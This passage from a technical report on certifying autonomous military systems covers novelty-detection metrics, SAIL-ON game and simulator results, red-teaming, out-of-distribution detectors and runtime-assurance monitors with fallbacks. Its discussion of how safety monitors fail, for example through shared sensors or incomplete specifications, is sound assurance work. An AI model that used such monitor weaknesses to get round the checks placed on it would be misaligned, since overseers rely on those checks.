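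Three measures cover detection. A trial counts as correctly detected if the agent raises the alarm after the change and never before it. The detection delay is the number of episodes between the change and the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of trials with an alarm before the change.

Two more measures cover performance. Suppose the baseline wins 60 per cent of games before the change and 30 per cent after it, when the new agent wins 45 per cent. Dividing the agent's score by the baseline's earlier one gives 45 / 60 = 0.75, so the agent reaches three-quarters of normal performance. Comparing the two agents after the change gives 45 / (45 + 30) = 0.6, where 0.5 would mean they did equally well. Evaluators need both figures because some novelties make a task harder or easier for every agent. They also compare the first and last tenths of the episodes after the change to see whether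 the agent improved with experience.

### Why accuracy, precision and recall mislead

The usual measures mark each episode separately as right or wrong. Suppose a trial has 10 normal levels followed by 100 altered ones, and an agent reports novelty on every level. It is right on 100 of the 110 levels, so its accuracy (the share of correct answers) and its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) are both 91 per cent. Its recall (the share of altered levels that it flags) is 100 per cent. The agent gets these scores without distinguishing altered levels from normal ones. With 20 normal levels instead of 10, its accuracy would be 83 per cent.

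Pinto and colleagues found similar distortions when they tested two agents on 18 Angry Birds novelties, with 50 trials of each. On one novelty, an agent had 16 per cent accuracy although it never correctly detected the change. On another, the second agent had only 14 per cent accuracy, although it correctly detected the change in 54 per cent of trials and never raised a false alarm. In a third case, precision was 99 per cent although the agent raised the alarm too early in 16 per cent of trials.

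An evaluator cannot use a SAIL-ON detection rate directly as d in the risk budget, because d counts only novelty that the truck recognises in time to switch to its fallback. The agent that detected 54 per cent of changes took an average of 53 levels to do so. That delay may be acceptable in a game where the change is permanent, but a truck may meet a mattress only once. An evaluator could adapt the protocol by counting only alarms that come during the first altered episode, early enough to prevent harm.

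Comparing an agent with a baseline can also hide poor performance. On a scale where 0.5 means equal, one agent scored 0.74 against the baseline on altered levels but only 0.12 against the baseline's normal performance. It coped much better than a conventional agent but still did badly. Anyone authorising a truck needs to know how often it crashes, regardless of how other trucks perform.

### Results from the games

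*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent evaluation of its Monopoly agent, which played 100 games per trial against three simpler opponents. The evaluators classed each novelty as easy, medium or hard, and the table gives the results in that order.

| Novelty | Trials correctly detected | Games won after the change |
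|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
| New classes of object or action | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% |
| Changed attributes, such as rents | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| Changed board layout or colour sets | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% |

Detection rates were a poor predictor of win rates. The agent detected only 32 per cent of the hard layout changes but won 82 per cent of the games, more than in normal play. With the hard new classes, it detected twice as many changes as its best competitor but won only 29 per cent of the games, compared with the best competing win rate of 43 per cent. The difficulty labels were also unreliable, since the agent won more games after hard layout changes than after easy ones.

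In another blind Monopoly test, *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) describes a system that detected 73.8 per cent of the novelties with no false alarms. Its win rate did not always fall when it missed a novelty, so some of those it missed were probably harmless. A safety evaluator should therefore report the detection rate separately for novelties that could cause an accident.

In Angry Birds, Gamage and colleagues applied eight novelties to each of five physical tasks, such as rolling or sliding an object, and tested 11 agents. People far outperformed all the agents and typically adapted faster.

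### The Navy and SRI agent in a military simulator

SAIL-ON also had a military task. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a scoring system that gives an agent 1 point for destroying its target and half a point for recognising the novelty and aborting. The agent gets nothing if friendly forces suffer casualties or the mission exceeds its time limit.

An agent that maximises this score will attack whenever its chance of success is above 50 per cent, even if every failure kills a crew. A commander who values an abort at 0, a destroyed target at 1 and a lost aircraft at −10 would attack only if the chance of success were above 91 per cent. The original scores are reasonable for comparing research agents, but a safety evaluator should set scores according to the actual harm.

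*Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, by Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, describes a test of HYDRA, an agent from the US Navy and the research institute SRI International. HYDRA's aircraft had to destroy a radar station while avoiding surface-to-air missiles. Each campaign had 20 battles, and a novelty appeared at a random point. HYDRA predicts how each battle should end and compares the prediction with the result. If they differ greatly, it looks for a change to its model of the world that would explain the difference, such as a longer missile range.

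| Novelty | Detected | False alarms | Target destroyed after the change | Aircraft surviving after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected site beside the target | 100% | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Longer missile range | 100% | 22% | 9% | 64% |
| Tougher target | 100% | 17% | 64% | 93% |
| Severe weather | 94% | 0% | 71% | 100% |

A version of the agent that could not adapt destroyed no targets after any of these changes, so HYDRA was a clear improvement. HYDRA's low figure in the first row is a success because the right response was to abort.

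For all four novelties, the false alarm rate and the share of targets destroyed before the change add up to 100 per cent. HYDRA therefore seems to have flagged ordinary failures as novelty, which is a risk for any detector that relies on bad outcomes.

A more serious limit is that HYDRA reasons only after a battle has ended, so this kind of agent cannot adapt until a first failure has occurred. HYDRA learned about the protected site, for example, from a news report that the site had been destroyed.

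The results also may not extend to other novelties. The developers chose by hand which parts of its model HYDRA could change, including missile range, target toughness, weather zones and protected sites near a target. The four novelties in the table match that list. Several of the people who adapted HYDRA had also helped to write the programme's catalogue of military novelties, so those preparing for the novelties were less separate from those inventing them than in Monopoly.

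HYDRA sometimes did the right thing for the wrong reason. When advanced enemy jets appeared, it could conclude that the missiles had a longer range. It then kept its aircraft farther away and happened to avoid the jets as well. A tester who recorded only the outcome would expect HYDRA to cope with jets elsewhere, but it might not.

### What the programme taught and what followed

Holder and colleagues conclude that agents can cope with novelty through resilience as well as adaptation. Some agents that could not adapt still performed well because their methods did not depend on what had changed. This matters for certification because a system that stays fixed between updates is easier to approve.

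The teams also taught agents to describe what had changed, but this did not significantly improve their ability to adapt. No one found a clear way to measure in advance how difficult a novelty would be, so a requirement to pass "ten difficult novelties" would leave much open to dispute.

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme finished in 2023, and its teams have published papers and some of their software. Holder and colleagues list large language models as a direction for future work, so the detection rates above mostly describe older, specialised agents. They are a poor guide to what current AI can do. The test protocol is still useful because it does not depend on how an agent works.

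### Withheld test sets

Most programme offices could not pay for six evaluation teams, but they can combine several cheaper methods. One is the withheld set of out-of-distribution samples that Manual 5000.101 already requires. For the truck, the evaluator inspects the training data and writes a definition of what counts as absent from it. A separate team finds 100 objects that fit this definition and photographs them on the depot road, mixed with familiar objects. The evaluator then runs the detector on the photographs, using a computer the developer cannot access, and releases only the totals.

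The team should photograph familiar and unfamiliar objects with the truck's own camera. If all the unfamiliar objects came from another camera, the detector could score well just by picking up that camera's slightly different colours. Kejriwal and Thomas faced a similar problem, because a Monopoly agent could look for telltale changes in the game's data. They relied partly on developers' good faith not to do this. A company with a contract at stake has more reason to exploit such cues, so removing them is safer.

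A test set can leak even if nobody outside the evaluation team sees an image. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a detector, each with a true detection rate of 80 per cent, for testing on the same 100 objects and keeps the version with the best score. If the versions make independent errors, the winner will score about 87 per cent on average through luck alone. The evaluator should limit the number of attempts and use new objects for the final decision.

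### Searching for the boundary of failure

Testers can use automated search to find the point at which a system starts to fail. Suppose that in simulation an autonomous truck stops for a box 100 cm high but hits one 10 cm high. The software tries 55 cm, then keeps testing the midpoint of whichever range contains the change. It finds the boundary to within a centimetre in about seven runs, whereas testing every centimetre would take about 90. With several factors, such as height, contrast and sun angle, the software looks for neighbouring settings with different outcomes and adds runs between them. Testers then check the most important points with a real truck.

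The Department of Defense guidebook warns that this method needs a sufficiently representative simulator. If the simulator draws thin chains as broken lines, the search may report failures that would not happen with a real camera. If it leaves out glare, the search will miss the failures that glare causes. Even with a perfect simulator, the search can miss a small pocket of failures far from the main boundary, for example at the one height where a box lines up with the horizon.

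The results also do not measure how often the truck fails in use. If 400 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, that is because the test software was searching for collisions.

### Randomised simulation

In automatic domain randomisation, the tester gives the simulator a range for each factor, such as lighting, weather, obstacle size and sensor noise. Software then runs thousands of scenes with values drawn at random from these ranges, and records the settings so that engineers can replay any failure. This is an easy way to find unexpected combinations of familiar factors.

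However, random draws are an inefficient way to find rare failures. If the truck fails only when three independent factors are all in the most extreme 1 per cent of their ranges, an average of one scene in a million will meet that condition, and 100,000 runs would have about a 10 per cent chance of including one. The simulator also can't produce an escaped horse if nobody has built a model of a horse.

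Developers also use this technique for training, so if the truck learned from scenes drawn from the same ranges, the test scenes will be new only in their details. The evaluator should choose the ranges independently and include some settings and objects that the developer's simulator lacks.

### Red teams as adaptive adversaries

A red team acts as an enemy and tries to make the autonomous truck fail. The evaluator first decides what the team may know, what equipment it may use and how long it has. The team watches the truck and changes tactics after each attempt. Once developers have fixed the faults it finds, a different team repeats the exercise, because the first may keep returning to its favourite methods.

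The useful results are the time, money and knowledge the team needed. If three people with cardboard can make the truck leave the road after two days of practice, an enemy probably can too. Failure after two days would show little about what an enemy could do in two months. The guidebook notes that a red team's assumptions about the adversary may be wrong, and the rules of the exercise can make this worse. For example, a team forbidden to touch the road surface won't discover that the truck follows false lane markings.

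Holder and colleagues point out that adversaries can use AI to search for weaknesses, so the red team should have similar tools. They also mention attacks that use cyclic patterns of stones against Go programs. These attacks show that a program can play extremely well against ordinary opponents and still have a weakness that a determined attacker can exploit.

### Live exercises

Langley notes that live exercises, which use real equipment in real places, offer few opportunities to introduce novelty, so researchers rely on simulators. The Department of Defense recommends starting mainly with computer models, then gradually adding people in simulators and real equipment. Surrogate vehicles can reduce the cost. Flight software, for example, might first control a foam hobby aircraft and later a modified fighter.

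To test the truck, the army could put its software in an older vehicle with the same sensors and a safety driver. Exercise staff would place unfamiliar objects on some trips but not others, without telling the driver or the developer which. They would record when the vehicle began to slow, whether it stopped in time and what the driver did.

Live tests are only partly realistic. Staff will use a foam boulder because a real one could kill the driver, but foam may reflect radar quite differently from rock. A driver who sees an ambulance waiting beside the road will know that something is about to happen. Live testing also allows few trials, perhaps 30 in a week.

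The evaluator can at least use those 30 trials to check whether the simulator is reliable, by recreating each one in simulation and comparing the outcomes. If nine don't match, the army should not rely on 3,000 other simulated runs until engineers have explained why.

### From invented novelties to future ones

Suppose the truck recognises all 20 of the unfamiliar objects in a test. By the formula for failure-free tests, the evaluator can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its detection rate is at least

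0.05^(1/20) = 86 per cent.

This just meets the 85.7 per cent that the risk budget requires at a novelty rate of one in 1,000 missions. But the claim applies only if the novelties the truck encounters in service resemble the ones the testers invented.

The 20 trials must also involve 20 different novelties. If the evaluator uses four objects five times each, the truck may succeed every time because it happens to recognise those four. Counting each object once gives a lower limit of only 47 per cent. The Angry Birds experiment had 900 trials per agent but only 18 novelties. The repeated trials measured performance on each novelty more precisely but added no new ones.

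Random sampling can justify part of the claim. Suppose the evaluator collects 400 possible novelties and draws 20 at random. If the truck recognises all 20, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that it would recognise at least 86 per cent of the 400. Applying this result to novelties in service requires judgement, because nobody can randomly sample events that have not happened. If only half of future novelties resemble those in the pool, and the truck misses all the others, the lower limit falls to 43 per cent. If the truck misses every novelty unlike those in the pool, the pool would have to represent more than 99 per cent of future novelties to support the 85.7 per cent requirement.

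The evaluator can roughly check this judgement against past surprises. The supply truck's trial log contained 40 types of encounter that appeared only once. The evaluator could ask people who have not seen the log to list possible novelties, then count how many of the 40 they listed. If they listed 26, the pool covers about 65 per cent of that sample, and the worst-case detection rate is 0.65 × 0.86, or 56 per cent. This estimate is based on one route and one period, but it is better than assuming the list is complete.

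Another check compares lists of novelties that two teams make separately. If one team lists 60 novelties, the other lists 50, and 20 appear on both lists, a standard method for estimating animal populations gives an estimated total of 60 × 50 / 20 = 150. Together the teams have listed 90, so about 60 are missing. People with similar training tend to think of the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

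The people who invent novelties for a test should have varied experience. Drivers know what falls off trucks, local people know what the river does in spring, and intelligence officers know what the enemy has tried elsewhere. The system's developers can suggest weaknesses, but they shouldn't choose or see the final test. A novelty generator can add combinations that none of these people would think of. DARPA preferred generators with unpredictable output to ones that select from a long list written in advance. But even an unpredictable generator can only use the kinds of change built into it.

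The evaluator also has to remove novelties that don't affect performance. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) tests invented Monopoly novelties by comparing agents' win rates with and without them. The same approach would work for the truck, but the evaluator should use more than one driving program, since a novelty that doesn't affect one may affect another.

Human trials can help show whether a novelty is a reasonable test. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) gave 20 volunteers altered Angry Birds levels and counted how many shots they needed to notice the change. If competent drivers all fail to notice an obstacle, a self-driving truck that also fails to notice it has done no worse than they did, though the obstacle is still dangerous.

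The evaluator can then draw novelties from the pool at random, with a minimum number from each of the eight types. If strange objects are far more common than changed rules in the trial log, the final calculation should give strange objects more weight. For novelties created by an enemy, the evaluator should use the worst result instead of the average.

Every test uses up some of the pool. Once a developer has retrained the truck on a novelty, passing a test with that novelty shows only that the retraining worked. In the blind Monopoly test, the evaluators kept the missed novelties secret so that the developers could not tailor the system to them. Secrecy is sensible in a research competition, but an evaluator who knows that a truck will run over a certain kind of obstacle has to tell the developer. The evaluator should then retire that novelty and test the new version on others, including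 some of the same type. A pool of 400 novelties is enough for 20 tests of 20 novelties each, or fewer tests if the developer sees a wider selection after a failure.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check the results, as Holder and colleagues acknowledge. Kejriwal and Thomas periodically gave developers small sets of novelties that had already been used in tests and kept the rest hidden. A safety regulator could go further and publish every retired novelty with its test results, so that outsiders could judge whether the tests had been too easy.

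## Detecting novelty in operation and falling back safely

Tests before deployment can estimate how often a truck will encounter something unfamiliar, but on the road the truck has to detect it in time and respond safely. Many designs start with an out-of-distribution detector, which scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

### How detectors compute a score

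The simplest detectors use the network's own confidence. A network that sorts pictures into trucks, people and animals gives each category a probability. The detector accepts the picture if the highest probability is 0.98 and raises an alarm if it is 0.40. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that this method measures uncertainty about which known label fits, not whether any of them fits. A network trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them.

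Other detectors measure distance in feature space. Before choosing a label, the network reduces the picture to a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers, called features. Developers calculate each category's average features and how much they normally vary. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from a new picture to the nearest average, scaled by that variation, so a difference of 2 counts for far more in a feature that usually varies by 0.5 than in one that varies by 10. This method fails if the network never learned the features that distinguish new objects from familiar ones. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the distance score separated dogs from familiar pictures barely better than chance.

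A third family of methods detects novelty without the classifier. A density model estimates how probable a picture is, given the training pictures. An autoencoder compresses each picture and rebuilds it, and a poor copy suggests novelty. But a blank wall is easy to rebuild even if no training picture showed one, and some density models assign higher probabilities to novel pictures than to familiar ones.

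Developers can also run several versions of a network side by side in operation and treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement proves no more here than in testing, and Li and colleagues found that such ensembles do not solve the underlying problem.

### Thresholds and measured performance

Researchers usually set the threshold using familiar data alone. They run the detector on, say, 10,000 familiar pictures held back from training and choose the threshold that lets 9,500 pass. They then report the share of novel pictures that also pass. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) defines this measure and a second one, AUROC, which covers all thresholds. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random novel picture as stranger than a random familiar one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing and 100 per cent is perfect.

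In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) compared 11 detectors on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table shows how often one of the better detectors, a distance-based one, missed novelty on two of the networks. "Far" novelty differs clearly from the training categories, while "near" novelty resembles them.

| Set of novel pictures | Missed with ConvNeXtV2-B, a newer network | Missed with ResNet-50, an older network |
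|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (far) | 1% | 25% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 9% | 37% |
| Textures (far) | 29% | 5% |
| NINCO (near) | 25% | 68% |
| SSB-hard (near) | 49% | 85% |

A supplier could therefore quote a detection rate of 99 per cent or 51 per cent for the same detector on the same network. The newer network is better at some things but much worse on textures.

Detectors are even weaker when familiar objects look slightly different. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports AUROC values of 54 to 59 per cent for most detectors on two image sets close to ImageNet. The values were around 74 to 76 per cent for deliberately corrupted images.

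Lee and Kang show that when a detector is tuned on examples of novelty, most of the apparent gain comes from learning to recognise the example datasets. On a smaller collection of pictures, CIFAR-100, a tuned detector reached an AUROC of 94.5 per cent on new pictures from a dataset used in its tuning, but only 74.7 per cent on a dataset left out of the tuning. This is worse than the 80.8 per cent reached by an untuned detector. Adjusting a single constant on a separate validation set did no harm. An evaluator should therefore take novel objects from sources that the developer has never used for tuning.

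Updating the network can also change how well its detector works. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 and found that no detector was best for all of them. Up to the original network's accuracy of about 76 per cent, novelty detection tended to improve with accuracy. Above that, it got slightly worse on average. A team that improves its network should measure the detection rate again, even if the detector is unchanged.

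### What a detector cannot learn

Novelty detection also has mathematical limits. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend a result they published in 2022. They call detection learnable if a single training method, using only familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the data grows, for every kind of novelty in a stated range. No such method exists if the range is unrestricted.

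Detecting novelty is difficult when familiar and novel inputs overlap. In thick dust, for example, a familiar truck and an unfamiliar farm machine might produce the same picture. Whether the detector should raise an alarm then depends on how often each one turns up. A million more pictures of trucks would not settle this, because the training data would still contain no farm machines.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs do not overlap. In that case, detection is learnable for detectors built from standard fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet that condition, but this hardly helps because the number is so large. There are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of just 10 by 10 pixels, so a detector cannot rely on having seen most of the familiar ones.

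Fang and colleagues find that detection is still learnable in narrower cases, such as for images when the novel ones differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker definition of learning, under which several of the negative results become positive. Some cases remain unlearnable, including some where familiar and novel data do not overlap.

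No detector can be guaranteed to detect novelty in general, though one may still detect a mattress in the road. A developer should therefore claim a detection rate only for a described class, such as stationary solid objects at least 30 cm high.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A system may handle an unusual input correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the example of a traffic sign reader built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may appear in too few training pictures for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign that was well represented in training. A detector that compares inputs with the training data is unlikely to flag such a sign, even though the car will misread it.

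Conversely, the network may handle an unusual input correctly. Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, shows that whether a raindrop on the lens changes a network's answer depends on the drop's size and position. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, therefore argue that engineers should judge monitors by how many wrong predictions they discard. This also avoids arguments about what counts as unusual. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that even the training set often contains images that the network gets wrong.

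Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested this on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The network made an error in 20.2 per cent of 2,212 test images. They added three monitors, first separately and then together.

| Monitor | What it checks | Errors caught | Images wrongly rejected, as a share of all images |
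|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Aircraft's position and attitude | 23% | 16% |
| Input | Brightness, saturation and similar properties | 20% | 15% |
| Network | Whether internal values resemble those behind correct answers | 20% | 7% |
| All three | | 48% | 31% |

The monitors caught largely different errors, so combining them helped. But together they rejected 41 per cent of the images, and 17.7 per cent of the accepted images still contained an error. A pilot who used only accepted images would have been slightly safer but would often have had no image. These were simple monitors on a small network, with a strict definition of error, so better designs may perform much better. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too large for safety-critical use.

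A more direct approach is to check whether the internal features a network normally depends on for its answer are present. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if those features are absent, even when the picture looks normal and the output is confident. Rushby suggests checking whether labels change smoothly over time. If a car's vision system outputs "stop sign, stop sign, stop sign, birdcage, stop sign", one of the labels is wrong.

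### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when novelty is rare. Suppose one mission in 1,000 meets a novel condition, the detector recognises 85.7 per cent of these, and it raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of ordinary missions. In 100,000 missions there will be:

- 100 with novelty, of which the detector recognises about 86
- 99,900 without novelty, of which 4,995 produce a false alarm.

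Only 86 of the 5,081 alarms (1.7 per cent) are real. An operator who investigates them all will find about 58 false alarms for each real one, and will probably stop taking alarms seriously. False alarms at this rate would also amount to five times the depot truck's failure budget.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more novelty. Suppose the scores of ordinary and novel missions follow two bell curves of equal width, and the detector has an AUROC of 95 per cent. With false alarms in 5 per cent of missions, it detects 75 per cent of novel ones. If the team reduces false alarms to the truck's limit of one in 500 missions, the detector catches only 29 per cent. To catch 90 per cent at that false-alarm rate, it would need an AUROC of about 99.8 per cent.

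The usual research threshold is even less suitable because it applies to single pictures. A truck that takes ten pictures a second for half an hour takes 18,000. If one familiar picture in 20 fails the check, the truck gets 900 false alarms in one mission. The developer could require eight suspicious pictures out of ten before the truck reacts. That would prevent false alarms from brief glitches, but not from a strange shadow that stays in view. It can also take a second, during which a truck at 40 km/h travels 11 metres.

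It may be better to make the response to an alarm less disruptive. If the truck only slows down for a weak alarm, and stops only when the alarm persists or the object comes close, a false alarm delays it by a few seconds. The truck can then use a more sensitive detector.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance depends less on recognising novelty, because a simple monitor checks whether the vehicle is approaching a dangerous state, whatever the reason. If it is, a switch transfers control from the learned component to a fallback that engineers have verified by conventional methods. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a verified baseline controller.

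The aviation standard for this design is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It covers aircraft that contain functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards, and it presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring such functions during design. An earlier version applied only to uncrewed aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who are engineers from the FAA, Boeing and other organisations, discuss that version in a paper.

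The safety argument depends on the monitor, the switch and the fallback. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) says that all three must have a higher level of assurance than the function they guard, and that no failure of the learned component may disable the monitor. Any software that cleans up images before the monitor uses them needs the same high level of assurance.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses Auto GCAS, an aircraft system, as its main example. Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts where an automatic recovery manoeuvre would take the aircraft. When that path comes too close to the ground, Auto GCAS takes over and flies the manoeuvre. It does not need to detect whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or mistaken. The tutorial also describes a gentler alternative, a filter that makes the smallest correction needed to keep the aircraft safe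 instead of replacing the controller.

A monitor could make the system much more reliable. Under the theory Rushby describes, engineers can multiply the chance that the main function fails by the chance that the monitor contains a fault. If the truck's learned driver fails dangerously in one mission in 1,000, and engineers are 99 per cent sure that the monitor has no faults, the combined chance of failure is one in 100,000. But a monitor can meet its specification and still be useless if the specification leaves out the hazard. The calculation also assumes that the fallback works.

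### A switching rule for the depot truck

Suppose the depot truck has a laser scanner, separate from the camera, that measures the distance to anything solid in its lane. The fallback brakes at 3 metres per second squared. From the scanner's measurement to full braking takes one second:

- 0.2 seconds to process the measurement
- up to 0.1 seconds until the monitor's next check
- 0.3 seconds to confirm the object with further measurements
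- 0.4 seconds for the brakes to build up pressure.

The switch must act while the truck can still stop. At speed v, with reaction time t and braking rate a, it hands control to the fallback when the distance falls to

vt + v² / 2a + 5 metres,

where the last term is a margin.

| Speed | Travel before full braking | Braking distance | Distance at which the switch acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 m | 5 m | 16 m |
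| 40 km/h | 11 m | 21 m | 37 m |
| 60 km/h | 17 m | 46 m | 68 m |

If the scanner sees an object at 60 metres and the truck is travelling at 40 km/h, the learned driver has about two seconds to deal with the object before the switch acts. At 60 km/h, the switch would have to act before the scanner could see the object, so the monitor also has to limit the truck to about 55 km/h. When the object has gone, the monitor should wait for several seconds of clear road before returning control to the learned driver, or control could switch back and forth.

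The rule works for a mattress, a goat or a fallen drone because the monitor does not need to classify them, but it fails if the novelty makes one of its assumptions false. If oil on the road halves the braking rate, the truck will still be moving at about 25 km/h when it hits the object. The scanner also does not measure the depth of a flood. The Department of Defense guidebook lists defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time among the main difficulties of runtime assurance.

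A safe manoeuvre can still cause the mission to fail. The 2026 driving framework also checks that each high-level command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. For the supply truck, such a check could reject a detour that avoids an obstacle but leaves too little fuel to reach the base.

### When the monitor shares the failed sensor

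A monitor that uses the same camera as the learned driver may fail at the same moment. Suppose the driver and the monitor each miss one dangerous object in 100, independently. Both will miss the same object about once in 10,000 encounters. If one encounter in 1,000 happens in dust that blinds them both, they will both miss about 11 objects in 10,000. Dust causes about 10 of those 11 misses, so improving either component's performance in clear air would barely reduce the total.

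Dario and colleagues saw a related effect when they added heavy noise to the runway pictures. The network made errors on 82 per cent of them, and the monitor that read its internal values caught only 6 per cent of those errors. The monitor that checked the pictures caught every error, but only because it rejected every picture. Dario and colleagues recommend checking the input for disturbances before it reaches the network.

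A second kind of sensor helps if the conditions that blind it differ from those that blind the first. Radar usually works better than a camera in dust, though it may miss a foam mattress. Rushby raises the possibility of sharing sensors but interpreting their data independently. This would protect against a mistake in the network but not against mud on a shared lens.

Rushby also thinks monitors for basic safety rules would "surely have prevented" the Tempe crash and two fatal Tesla crashes. This is plausible for Tempe, but only if Uber had been willing to let a monitor brake, and Uber had delayed the car's own braking to avoid false alarms.

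### When no safe state exists

A fallback needs somewhere safe to go, and that depends on the situation.

| System | Usual fallback | Where it becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Supply truck | Stop | On a railway crossing or under fire |
| Ship | Emergency stop | In front of a vessel that cannot turn in time |
| Survey submarine | Surface | Under ice or in a shipping lane |
| Ship's missile defence | Hold fire | When the incoming missile is real |
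| Airliner | Hold pitch and thrust | Near high ground |

In the extreme case of Air France flight 447, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic in 2009 and the autopilot disconnected. According to Rushby, there was no truly safe way to fly at that point. The crew lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Pilots are told to hold pitch and thrust when they cannot trust the speed readings, and Rushby argues that automation could do at least as well.

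Rushby wants automation that keeps operating instead of disconnecting, but concedes that this falls outside standard certification concepts. A last-resort mode could become an excuse for weak engineering, or could switch on by accident during normal flight. Certifiers cannot ask for proof that the mode is safe, because nothing is safe in the conditions it is meant for, but they could reasonably ask for evidence that it is better than disconnecting and that false activations are rare.

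### Handing over to a person in seconds

Many designs use a human as the fallback. Rushby complains that current automation disengages when conditions get difficult and leaves the pilot to deal with them without warning. Pilots hand over control to each other in a structured way, with one saying "your airplane" and the other replying "my airplane". Automation should at least do the same, and keep flying until the pilot has taken control.

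A human fallback can be too slow to prevent a collision. Suppose a remote operator takes five seconds to look at the screen, understand the scene and press the brake. At 40 km/h, the truck travels 56 metres in that time and needs another 21 to stop, but the object came into view at only 60 metres. To keep the same 5-metre margin as before, the truck could drive no faster than about 31 km/h. If sending the video and the command adds two seconds of delay, the limit falls to 24 km/h.

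An operator who has seen nothing go wrong for months may also need more than five seconds to take over. The developer should measure takeover times with unannounced alarms during long, uneventful shifts, and design for the slow responses rather than the average. It would be better for the truck to stop itself and then prompt the operator for a decision. If stopping is safe, the operator can take a minute to decide whether the object is a mattress or a mine.

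### Systems that adapt in operation

Stopping for every unfamiliar thing can make a system useless, so some researchers want it to adapt instead. The least disruptive way to adapt is to choose among behaviours that engineers have already tested. Langford trains separate models that predict when a condition will make a learned component fail, so the system can change its behaviour before the failure. The tests of each behaviour remain valid, but engineers also have to test how the system chooses between behaviours.

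Vázquez and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee for this kind of adaptation. Each time their simulated ship updates its model, a program recalculates the chance of failure. If the chance is too high, the software rules out the most dangerous situation and repeats the calculation. In the experiment, it could rule out up to four situations, which the ship avoided by making an emergency stop.

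The calculation is exact, but the experiment's limit was so lenient that a ship with nearly a 6 per cent chance of a near-catastrophic collision in each situation would have passed. The probabilities are only estimates, which is a serious weakness just after conditions change. A ship that has been through ten of the new situations without failing could still have a true failure rate of about 26 per cent. The guarantee also covers only situations that the ship's model can describe.

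Once a system retrains itself in the field, its test results describe an earlier version of it. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable until the vehicle reaches a brown road. Retraining can also slowly overwrite what the system first learned, and the system is most likely to forget situations that are rare but important.

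Suppose the depot truck passes 2,995 random test missions without a failure, which supports a claim of less than one failure in 1,000. It then drives 20 missions a day and retrains itself every night, so each version drives only 20 missions. Unless the team can show that each new version is at least as good as the last, a day without failures supports only the claim that the day's version fails in less than about 14 per cent of missions.

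There is still a case for learning in the field, because, as the guidebook points out, a system that adapts could have a significant advantage over one whose responses an enemy can predict. Runtime assurance offers a compromise in which the learned driver may change but the monitor, the switch and the fallback stay fixed. The truck's stopping rule remains valid however much the driver is retrained, because the rule does not depend on how the driver makes decisions. If a novelty detector uses the driver's internal features, however, retraining changes those features, so the team would have to reset the detector's threshold and measure its detection and false alarm rates again for each new version.

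## Applying the requirements to systems built on general-purpose models

The depot truck's stopping rule works the same way whatever software drives the truck. Most of the other requirements are based on the assumption that developers trained the driving software for one job, on data they collected themselves. General-purpose models don't fit that assumption, because developers train them on broad data first and adapt them to particular tasks later, if at all. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, and often pictures, and can answer questions or plan a series of steps. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements for a robot or vehicle.

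### What broad training changes

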